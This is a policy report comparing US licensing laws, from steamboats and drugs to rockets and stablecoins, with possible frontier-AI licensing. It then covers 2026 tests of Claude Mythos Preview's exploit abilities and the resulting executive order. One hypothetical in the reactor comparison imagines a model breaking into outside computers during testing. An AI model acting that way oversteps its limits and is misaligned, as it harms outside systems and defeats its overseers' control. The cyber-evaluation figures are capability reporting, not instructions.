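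Ballentine concludes that the 1938 clause saved the country from a tragedy worse than the elixir. This is largely fair, though she was writing for the FDA's magazine. But the clause left a large gap by allowing exemptions for drugs under investigation. About 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia calls an unregulated clinical trial, and the usual count of affected American births is 17.

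A bill was again pending. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high. He wanted to make companies share their patents with competitors, but the industry fought him, and by the early summer of 1962 a Senate committee had removed most of the provisions he cared about. On July 15 the Washington Post told Kelsey's story, and public interest in drug safety rose sharply. Both houses passed a revised bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10.

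Manufacturers accepted stricter testing but still won on patents. The scandal saved the parts of the bill related to the harm and helped pass new provisions that FDA officials had drafted, but it did little for Kefauver's original purpose.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* forbade anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. Officials had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The law also let the government demand reports of animal tests before a company gave a new drug to people, and it generally required investigators to obtain patients' consent.

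### Why positive approval shifts the burden of delay

The 1938 Act already required companies to prove that a new drug was safe. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that applications took effect automatically after sixty days unless the agency intervened, until the 1962 law required the agency's explicit approval.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, applies on March 1 to release its model Heron, and the agency has too few experts to review it. Under the 1938 rule, Larkfield may release Heron on April 30 if the agency has not responded. Officials can postpone that date to August 28 at the latest, and by then they must refuse the application or allow the release. Under the 1962 rule, the agency is also due to decide by August 28, but if it misses the deadline, Heron stays off the market until the agency approves it. Larkfield can complain to Congress or ask a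 court to order a decision.

An agency's lack of staff therefore lets more products through under the older rule and holds more back under the newer one. The newer rule also changes who wants the agency to have money. Drug companies had little reason to pay for faster reviews while the FDA's silence allowed their drugs to go on sale. In 1992, thirty years after the change, they supported a law under which they paid the FDA fees to hire more reviewers.

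An agency that leans towards delay, as Carpenter expects, also harms the public by keeping patients waiting for useful drugs. Delaying AI models could do more or less harm than delaying drugs, depending on whether rivals abroad release similar models during the review.

Kelsey's handling of thalidomide shows that a notification rule can work much like an approval rule in practice if an official can pause the deadline by rejecting an application as incomplete. A bill requiring a decision within sixty days would therefore give developers little assurance unless it also specified who decides whether an application is complete.

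### Steamboat boilers, 1838 and 1852

The steamboat industry was the first private industry whose machinery Congress regulated for safety. Congress had considered bills on boilers since an explosion in New York harbour in 1824, and the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to study why boilers burst. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people. President Van Buren signed a steamboat safety law about ten weeks later, on July 7.

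The 1838 law required owners to hold a licence and have their boilers inspected every six months. But it did not specify how to test a boiler or what pressure was safe. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who needed little proof of skill. The owners paid them for each inspection. Explosions continued, and by the end of 1848 the commissioner of patents had counted more than 2,500 deaths in some 230 explosions since the early days of steam.

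Congress was already considering a replacement law when several more steamers exploded, burned or sank in 1852, including the Saluda, which blew up in Missouri in April, and the Henry Clay, which burned on the Hudson in July. The new law followed on August 30. It required engineers and pilots on passenger steamers to obtain licences and created a corps of supervising inspectors. It also set a maximum boiler pressure and required inspectors to test boilers with water at one and a half times their working pressure.

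Many owners disliked both laws, and opponents in Congress saw inspection as an attack on private property. The 1852 law left out freight boats, ferries and tugs, so fewer businesses had a reason to object. The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that decades of explosions had gradually changed what Americans thought the federal government could do to private business. If he is right, no single disaster was responsible for the stronger law.

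### Radio after the Titanic, 1912

About 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank in April 1912. Several radio bills were already before Congress, because the Navy had complained for years that amateur operators interfered with its messages. The Senate had also just consented to an international radio treaty that required governments to license stations. The Radio Act became law on August 13 and required federal licences for radio stations and their operators.

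Licensing was only loosely connected to the deaths. The radio operator on the Californian, a ship near the Titanic, had gone to bed and missed the distress calls. A separate law in July responded by requiring a constant radio watch on large passenger ships. Licensing addressed the Navy's complaint about interference, which seemed more urgent after false radio reports that the Titanic was safe and under tow. The licensing act limited most amateurs to short wavelengths that experts then considered nearly worthless. Commercial companies such as Marconi had to accept new duties but gained clearer airwaves.

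The licence was also weak, closer in practice to registration. The government's lawyers advised that the Secretary of Commerce and Labor could not refuse a qualified American applicant, and a federal court later agreed. Congress did not create a commission with real power to refuse licences until 1927, after courts had undermined the old system and radio stations were interfering with each other's broadcasts.

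### Medical devices after the Dalkon Shield, 1976

The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device that the A. H. Robins Company began selling nationally in 1971. It caused severe infections, and about twenty American women died. Robins suspended sales in June 1974 at the FDA's request. The agency could not require proof of safety before a device went on sale, unless it could argue that the device was a drug.

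By 1970 a government study group had already linked medical devices to about 10,000 injuries and 731 deaths over ten years, with most of the deaths caused by faulty heart valves. The Senate passed a device bill before Robins stopped selling the Dalkon Shield. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on May 28, 1976, 23 months after sales stopped.

Device makers mostly accepted regulation and bargained over its terms. The law divides devices into three classes and reserves full approval for the riskiest. A company can usually avoid full approval if its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but it must still notify the FDA 90 days before it starts selling. Far more devices have reached the market this way than through full approval.

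The law also overrode many state requirements for devices. California had adopted its own approval rule in 1970, and a single federal system had some value for companies that sold nationwide. Frontier AI developers face a similar choice between one federal system and separate state rules, now that several states have their own AI laws.

### Dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters, 2002

Letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill in the autumn of 2001. Congress already had a law to build on. In 1995 a man with links to white supremacists had bought plague bacteria by mail, and a 1996 law then required laboratories to register before they shipped or received certain pathogens. Under that law, a laboratory that already had anthrax could keep it without telling anyone.

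The Bioterrorism Act became law on June 12, 2002, about eight months after the first death from the anthrax letters. It required laboratories to register before possessing or using listed pathogens, and required the Justice Department to check the people with access to them. Congress called this registration, but it works as a licence because officials can refuse it and possession without it is a crime. Scientific societies largely supported registration but worried about the burden on research. No large industry had sales at stake.

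The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years. A scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the sender already had official access, and licensing his laboratory would not have stopped him. Frontier AI licensing would have the same weakness against a trusted employee who stole or misused a model.

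### Which features recur

The table compares the eight laws on five possible causes. Times run from the main disaster, except for thalidomide, where they run from the American newspaper story, and the Dalkon Shield, where they run from the end of sales. Some entries are judgements, especially those about which firms gained.

| Law | Harm | Time to law | Identifiable victims | Bill in waiting | Expert agency | Earlier disaster | Firms that gained |
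|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Over 100 deaths on the Moselle | 10 weeks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Several disasters in one year | Under 5 months | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Few |
| Vaccines and serums, 1902 | 22 deaths | 8 months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on a smaller scale | Yes, large makers |
| Radio, 1912 | About 1,500 deaths | 4 months | Yes | Yes | Partly, in the Navy | Yes, on a smaller scale | Some |
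| Drugs, 1938 | About 105 deaths | 8 months | Yes | Yes, without the key clause | Yes | Yes, on a smaller scale | Few |
| Drugs, 1962 | Over 10,000 birth defects, nearly all abroad | Under 3 months | Yes | Yes, later revised | Yes | Yes, the elixir | Few |
| Devices, 1976 | About 20 deaths | 23 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, heart valves | Some |
| Pathogens, 2002 | 5 deaths | 8 months | Yes | An older law to extend | Yes | Only a near miss | No |

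Every case had identifiable victims, most of them ordinary people who had taken a medicine or bought a ticket. The number of victims seems to matter less, since five deaths in 2001 led to a stricter rule than the 1,500 deaths in 1912 did. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed specialists, but it differs from all of these cases because it killed nobody.

Seven of the eight laws passed within nine months of the disaster, partly because Congress had usually worked on the subject for years and a bill was already waiting. Only the 1902 Act had no bill waiting, but it affected few companies and the main ones supported it. A licensing bill for frontier AI would affect some of the richest companies in the country, so the 1902 Act is a poor guide to how quickly Congress could write one from scratch.

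Support from firms that gain from a licence is useful but evidently not necessary, since such firms were prominent only in 1902. In most of the other cases, companies fought over the law's contents but did not block it. Congress made this easier by exempting freight boats in 1852, familiar drugs in 1938 and devices that resembled older ones in 1976. An AI bill that applied only to future models above a high threshold would take the same approach and give smaller developers less reason to oppose it.

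Having an expert agency is more closely linked to the quality of a rule than to whether Congress passes one. Congress passed the 1838 law without such an agency, and the law gave inspectors no standard to measure against. The Hygienic Laboratory and the FDA could define a safe product, or at least specify what a company should test. CAISI has tested frontier models but has no agreed standard for when a model is safe enough to release.

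Strict licensing often comes with a second law. Congress took 14 years to replace the weak steamboat law, 24 to end automatic approval of drugs, 15 to let officials refuse a radio licence, and six to extend the pathogen rules from shipment to possession. Three of these four changes followed another disaster. Between the two laws, officials gained experience, and the gaps in the first law became easier to point out.

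A stop-order or notification law for AI could therefore be a step toward licensing, even if its sponsors intend it as an alternative. It could also delay licensing by leading Congress to think it had dealt with the problem, as the steamboat law of 1838 may have done.

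## Licensing without a disaster, and disasters without licensing

The eight laws on steamboats, vaccines, radio, drugs, medical devices and pathogens all followed disasters, but nobody seems to have counted the comparable disasters after which Congress did nothing. If there were 20 comparable disasters in total, 40 percent led to licensing, but if there were 400, only 2 percent did. The disasters that led to no law would be hard to count, because historians often find disasters through the laws that followed. This selection problem affects much of the writing on crises and regulation.

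Successful cases can still show that a condition isn't necessary. If Congress created even one licence without a pending bill, for example, a pending bill isn't necessary. Showing that a condition isn't sufficient requires cases where it was present and no licence followed. All eight laws followed harm to identifiable victims, but the Deepwater Horizon blowout and many mass shootings also had identifiable victims and led to no licence. A fairer test therefore needs to include licences that Congress created without a disaster, and disasters or scares that led to something weaker than a licence.

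### Atomic energy, 1946 and 1954

The first federal law on atomic energy, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, went beyond licensing and put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material under government control. Licensing had only a minor role. According to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*, transfers of the material required a licence from the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC could license equipment that used the material only after Congress had ninety days to consider the economic and safety implications.

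Some of the strongest pressure for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came from the scientists who had built the bomb, and there was no industry campaign behind it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the scientists' opposition to an earlier bill that would have given the military oversight of nuclear policy. The Act gave the scientists a civilian commission and gave the government secrecy while the United States was the only country with the bomb. It followed the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had shown a year earlier what the technology could do, but it did not follow an accident. The AI equivalent of the Act would be a government takeover of frontier development.

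Eight years later, rivalry with the Soviet Union pushed policy the other way. Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that officials mainly feared falling behind other countries in civilian nuclear power. Forecasts of energy demand gave them no urgent reason to build reactors. In 1953, one AEC commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race" that could draw other countries towards Moscow.

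Both government and industry wanted a new law. President Eisenhower recommended one in February 1954, according to a letter reviewing the bill by the budget official Jones (1954). By then, twelve groups of industrial and utility companies were surveying reactor technology under agreements with the AEC, according to the official report *Reactor Development*. Companies had also told Congress that they could not make progress without access to restricted data.

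The 1954 act gave them that access. *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* also lists private ownership of reactors and more generous patent rights among its provisions, although the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) said the law would eventually relieve taxpayers of the cost of the commercial side of atomic energy. Utilities were still cautious about costs and accidents, and by August 1955 only five companies or consortiums had announced plans to build reactors. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a single accident to $560 million.

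The AEC could not write a general safety standard for reactors because designs varied and it had little experience of operating them, so it judged each application separately, with advice from a panel of outside experts. A company could get a construction permit by giving "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose an undue risk. It then needed a separate licence before it could load fuel and start the reactor.

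This let construction begin while safety questions were still open. The AEC also had to promote nuclear power, which Walker and Wellock think could influence its judgement on safety. In 1956 it granted a construction permit for a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, although its own expert panel had reservations. The reactor, Fermi 1, had a partial meltdown in 1966 but released little radiation.

### Rocket launches, 1984

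In September 1982 a Texas company called Space Services made the first successful launch of a privately financed American rocket. According to *Space Commercialization and the New Entrepreneurs* (Michaud, 1986), the company had spent six months and $250,000 in legal fees getting federal permission.

No single agency was in charge of approving launches. *The Commercial Development of Space and the Federal Regulatory Process* (Strine and Christensen, 1992) quotes a House report that listed three approvals every launch company needed: an arms export licence from the State Department, an experimental radio licence, and clearance to use controlled airspace. Depending on the launch, a company might need as many as fifteen more.

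So the companies lobbied for a single approving office. They leaned towards the Commerce Department, but President Reagan chose the Department of Transportation. FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry* attributes his choice to the department's experience of deregulating airlines and railroads. In his signing statement (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan presented the licensing law as a way to streamline duplicative procedures.

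Reagan had already put the Department of Transportation in charge of commercial launches by executive order eight months before the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. Congress and the industry still wanted a statute so that the executive branch could not later rearrange the system, according to The Space Review's *Congress and commerce in the final frontier (part 1)*. The Outer Space Treaty also required the government to authorise private launches, so leaving them unregulated was never an option.

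U.S. Congress' *Commercial Space Launch Act* (1984) requires a government licence before any launch from the United States. The Secretary of Transportation has 180 days to decide on an application, but a missed deadline does not authorise the launch. Companies must also admit federal observers to their launch sites and factories, and the secretary can halt a licensed launch immediately. However, the secretary must grant a licence to any applicant who meets the requirements, and other agencies, with a few exceptions, may not require their own licences.

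The benefits came slowly. Private companies couldn't compete with the subsidised space shuttle until Reagan took it out of most commercial work after the 1986 Challenger disaster, and the first licensed launch was in March 1989. By 1987 companies were telling Congress that insurance was a serious barrier. To address this, the government agreed in 1988 to pay claims above a company's required insurance, up to $1.5 billion, according to The Space Review. Like reactor owners, launch companies ended up with a licence and some protection from liability.

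### Stablecoins, 2025

Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, bars anyone but permitted issuers from issuing payment stablecoins in the United States. Permitted issuers include non-bank companies approved by the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator.

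Large issuers had asked for federal rules for years, partly because their legal position was shaky. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission warned one of them, Paxos, that it might sue over a coin the agency considered an unregistered security. It later dropped the matter, but a future commission could have revived it. The act settled the question by providing that a permitted issuer's stablecoin is not a security. It also gave issuers a federal status that could reassure banks and retailers.

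In exchange, issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins. Banks feared losing deposits and won a ban on issuers paying interest. The Treasury expected issuers to buy more of its short-term debt.

The GENIUS Act followed a disaster, but the industry's demand for legal status explains the law better. The stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, and it and its sister token lost about $40 billion in value. Congress took three more years to act, and for coins designed like TerraUSD it ordered only a study.

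The licence is also less strict than it looks. *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*, a law firm's memo, explains that a regulator has 120 days to decide once an application is substantially complete. Congress also made approval automatic if the regulator misses that deadline, as the 1938 drug law did. There is little evidence yet of how strictly regulators will use their power to refuse applications. Chapman's *GENIUS Act Rulemaking and Reporting Tracker* (2026) gives January 18, 2027, as the latest date for the act to take effect.

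Trump signed this licensing bill because the industry wanted it and his administration saw a benefit for the dollar, which complicates the view that no licensing bill could get past him. An AI licensing bill might be received differently if the main developers asked for it than if their critics wrote it.

### Recombinant DNA, 1976–1978

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines did not bind private companies. Among other things, they required weakened strains of bacteria that were less likely to survive outside a laboratory.

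Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first to take up the regulation of recombinant DNA research. Harvard and MIT agreed to stop the riskier experiments while a citizens' board studied them. In February 1977 the city let the work resume under standards that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found a near-consensus that some federal legislation would follow, with only its scope and strictness in question. Congress passed none of the sixteen bills its members introduced within a few years, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have set up a national commission to regulate the research.

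One reason is that the scientists changed their minds. In April 1977 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss sent the NIH director evidence that the guidelines, which he had helped to develop, could be less strict. In June, 137 delegates at a research conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. Both details come from Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article that sides firmly with the researchers.

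Universities also had good access to Congress. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that a House chairman had asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, though another congressman persuaded the chairman to use a different text. People who agreed on federal regulation still disagreed about preemption. The House version would have overridden stricter local rules, while Kennedy defended the right of cities such as Cambridge to set them.

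The guidelines also gave Congress a reason to drop the subject. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that other federal agencies had adopted them and that most companies were complying voluntarily. NIH could also loosen them without a vote in Congress. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, describes the long struggle to loosen them, which ended in December 1978, when he was NIH director.

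A law licensing recombinant DNA research would probably have been a mistake, at least in its stricter forms. The research has caused no known epidemic in the past half-century. Supporters of AI licensing should take this case seriously, because well-informed people were worried about that research too.

### Pipelines and chemical plants

On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel for five days. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and many stations ran out.

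Three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first mandatory cybersecurity directive for pipelines, which required operators to report incidents within 12 hours. A second in July ordered specific protections. TSA already had the power to issue emergency directives, so it needed no new law. Operators complained that the July directive was too rigid, and TSA rewrote it a year later to give them more choice of methods. They then had to get TSA's approval for their security plans, but they could keep their pipelines running during the review. In March 2022 Congress passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure generally, but neither that law nor the directives required operators to get a new licence.

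The chemical industry is more revealing because it allows a comparison within a single crisis. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people feared that terrorists would blow up a chemical plant near a city. By October 2001, Senator Jon Corzine had a bill that would have made high-risk plants assess their dangers and consider safer processes. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002, but chemical companies then lobbied hard against it, and it never reached a vote in the full Senate.

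That same summer, Congress required laboratories with dangerous pathogens to register. Part of the difference may be that the anthrax letters had killed people, while no one had attacked a chemical plant. But the laboratories also had no large industry behind them, which probably explains a good deal of it.

Congress created a chemical-site security programme in 2006 through a clause in a spending bill. High-risk sites needed the Department of Homeland Security's approval for their security plans, but the department could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure. Sites kept operating while they waited for approval. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that the remaining reviews could take another seven to nine years. Congress would hardly have tolerated that backlog if the law had kept plants closed until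 approval.

A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded the same year and killed 15 people. Its owners had never told the department about their ammonium nitrate. Congress renewed the programme in 2014 but did not turn it into a licence to operate.

The programme's legal authority had an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed. The department could no longer require plans or inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites. In September 2026, one colleague's objection stopped Senator Warner's AI safety bill in the same way. An expiry date would make an AI licensing bill easier to pass, but it could let one senator end the system years later, even if almost everyone else wanted to keep it.

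### Which conditions look necessary

With the 1954, 1984 and 2025 laws, there are eleven cases in which Congress created a licence or something close to one. The 1946 act is better left out because it created a monopoly. Most of the conditions that might seem necessary for licensing were missing in at least one of the eleven cases. A disaster isn't necessary, since companies' demand for a licence was enough in 1984. Congress had no pending bill in 1902 and no expert agency in 1838, so those aren't necessary either. Nor are firms that gain from the licence, although they seem to be the best substitute for a disaster. All four conditions probably help.

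Two conditions fit the cases better. One is that the main companies affected do not unite to fight the law to the end. In nearly all of the eleven cases, they supported the licence, bargained over its terms or lacked influence. The steamboat law of 1852 fits least well because many owners disliked it, but its exemptions reduced the number who did. By contrast, the proposals that chemical companies and biologists strongly opposed failed.

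The other condition is that influential people are dissatisfied with the alternatives to a licence. NIH's guidelines, TSA's directives and the Interior Department's reorganisation after Deepwater Horizon each gave Congress an alternative it could cite instead of requiring licences. An alternative doesn't always prevent a licensing law, though. Before the 1984 act, Reagan's executive order had already provided a single licensing office, but companies wanted something more durable.

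Neither claim has much support. Even if a condition really did hold in all eleven cases, and they were a random sample, it could still be absent from almost a quarter of all licensing laws, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The cases are not a random sample, because they are mostly famous ones, they span almost two centuries, and the drug laws built on one another. There are also only about four failures to compare them with. Anyone who judges whether an industry's opposition was united also knows how the vote turned out, which makes it tempting to see unity that fits the result.

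### How well the cases fit AI

Reactor companies wanted licences because the law had barred them from the market, launch companies because they faced a complicated set of approvals, and stablecoin issuers because they risked lawsuits. A frontier AI developer can usually release a model without anyone's permission, so a licence would mostly restrict what it can already do.

That could change if officials keep holding back models informally. A developer that doesn't know which office must agree, by what standard or by when, is in much the same position as Space Services in 1982. It might come to prefer one office with a 180-day deadline, especially if the licence also overrode state laws or limited the developer's liability. This route to licensing is speculative, but it doesn't require a disaster.

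The politics of AI look more like those of recombinant DNA. In both cases, researchers raised the alarm before the public had suffered much harm, local or state rules came first, and supporters of a federal law disagreed over whether it should preempt them. CAISI's voluntary testing could also give Congress an excuse to wait, as NIH's guidelines did. But NIH could cut off a laboratory's grants, and CAISI has no comparable power over developers. Biologists could also grow more confident as they repeated similar experiments, whereas a good record with older AI models is less reassuring because each new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

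The table compares the technologies on four features that affect whether a licence would work. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Speed of change | Ease of copying | Number regulated | Measurable safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, 1954 | Years per plant | Very hard | A handful of utilities | Partly, case by case |
| Rockets, 1984 | Years per vehicle | Hard | A handful of companies | Fairly good |
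| Stablecoins, 2025 | Fast | Easy for the code, hard for the reserves | A few large issuers, many small | Good for reserves |
| Recombinant DNA, 1977 | Fast | Easy for trained biologists | Many laboratories | Poor at first |
| Pipelines, 2021 | Slow for pipes, fast for attacks | Doesn't apply | About 100 operators | Partial |
| Chemical sites, 2006 | Slow | Doesn't apply | Thousands of sites | Partial |
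| Frontier AI, 2026 | Months per model | Very easy once the model is out | A handful of US developers | Poor |

Speed is a serious problem for a licence that covers one model at a time, because a developer may have a successor ready before a 180-day review ends. Licensing the developer instead would delay fewer releases, but officials would know less about each model. Rules also become outdated. The 1984 launch act did not cover spacecraft returning from orbit, and Congress did not fill that gap until 1998. The FAA did not have a single set of rules for all types of launch vehicle until 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* explains.

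Ease of copying matters most to licensing when regulators have nothing scarce to control. Anyone can copy a stablecoin's code, but not the billions of dollars in reserves behind it, which regulators inspect. Training a frontier AI model takes scarce computing power, which gives officials some control over who builds one. They have almost no control over a finished model once someone has published or stolen its weights (the numbers that training produces). A reactor owner could not lose control of a plant in that way. Export controls have a similar limit.

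Frontier AI, like nuclear reactors and rockets, has few developers, so a small licensing office could know every applicant well. But having few developers also makes informal control easier, because a president can telephone their chief executives. A few rich companies can also coordinate their lobbying more easily than hundreds of small ones.

AI compares worst with rockets and stablecoins on how well its safety can be measured. The FAA can estimate the chance that falling debris will hurt someone, and its rules allow no more than one expected casualty in 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a general-purpose model. But the AEC relied on expert judgement to license reactors for years, which weakens the argument that officials need a written standard before they can license anything. The chairman of its outside panel told Congress in 1956 that whether a hazard was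 acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Fermi 1 is a reason to ask who should exercise that judgement, and whether the agency that licenses a technology should also promote it.

The Sanders–Casar bill's separate approvals for development and deployment resemble the two steps of reactor licensing. That arrangement worked tolerably for reactors because a plant can't melt down before it has fuel, but an AI model can do harm before its release. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could get a permit to train Heron, and the model could then break into outside computers during testing, months before officials considered whether to let the public use it. A training permit would therefore need its own rules on security and testing, and officials would have to enforce them before they knew what the model could do.

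## Evidence of cyber and biological uplift and the 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eight weeks later President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to such models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) attributes the order partly to Mythos. In Tews's interview *Can cybersecurity policy keep up with AI*, the lawyer Kevin Frazier also traces it to the "Mythos moment". Developers had warned about biological weapons a year earlier, but no comparable order followed.

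### What the tests of Mythos Preview measured

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model found thousands of apparently serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's researchers placed a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, asked the model to find a flaw, and left it to work alone. Many copies worked on different files at once, and another copy filtered out trivial findings. Outside contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Outsiders couldn't check most of the other findings because over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret.

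The bigger change was in turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave its previous best model, Opus 4.6, several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview from general release.

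Anthropic had an interest in the results, so separate tests by the British government are important. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

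Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network was also an easy target. Nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

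In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model had completed the second simulation in three of ten attempts and the first in six. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then improved faster than even that estimate implied.

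None of these tests measured uplift in the strict sense, because none compared people who had the model with people who didn't. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Carlini and colleagues, in which Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. There was no control group, but one would have added little, because if a model does nearly all the work itself, its capability is a fair guide to the uplift it gives a beginner.

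### How Anthropic limited access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted release. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that maintain important software. The company wanted better safeguards before it made models of this class widely available. It also told US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities.

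No law required any of this. But the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on April 30, more than a month before the order, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic then expanded access from roughly 50 to 200 organisations on June 2, the day Trump signed the order, according to a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq. In October Anthropic opened a three-level access programme through which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models, including a newer version of Mythos.

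### From a possible review to a voluntary order

In early May, the White House was considering much stronger measures than it later adopted. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* relayed a New York Times report that a group of executives and officials might design a government review. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them. Kevin Hassett went further on May 6, calling for models to be proven safe first, "just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026).

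The Commerce Department meanwhile extended its existing voluntary system. On May 5 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the department's CAISI test powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) said CAISI might also run the new reviews.

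By the third week of May, officials had a draft of the order, and the White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him of industry fears that voluntary review could become de facto licensing and let China catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Some of Trump's own supporters also wanted action, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just urged him to make testing mandatory.

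Trump signed the order twelve days later. The main change cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the text otherwise nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22.

The clause stating that the order authorised no mandatory licensing was already in the leaked draft, so opponents did not win it by delaying the signature. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded in late May that the real objection was to the government having any settled role at all. The signing counts somewhat against this view, because Trump accepted the same role once it delayed developers less. Three months is a long delay when competitors release new models every few months. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank,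 pointed to six new models released in a recent three-month period. At that pace, it is also unclear how many reviews CAISI could have run at once.

### What section 3 of the order provides

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly concerns the government's own computers. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen their defences and sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software flaws. Section 3, on new models, gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

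Under section 3(a), they had to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military and intelligence networks, decides which models cross it. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only consults on the system's design.

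Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. A developer could offer the government as little as one day. The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to share the model with those partners, although news reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release. The order sets no interval between partner access and public release. Mondaq's analysis notes that it also includes no criteria for choosing partners, which matters to companies that want the same head start as their competitors.

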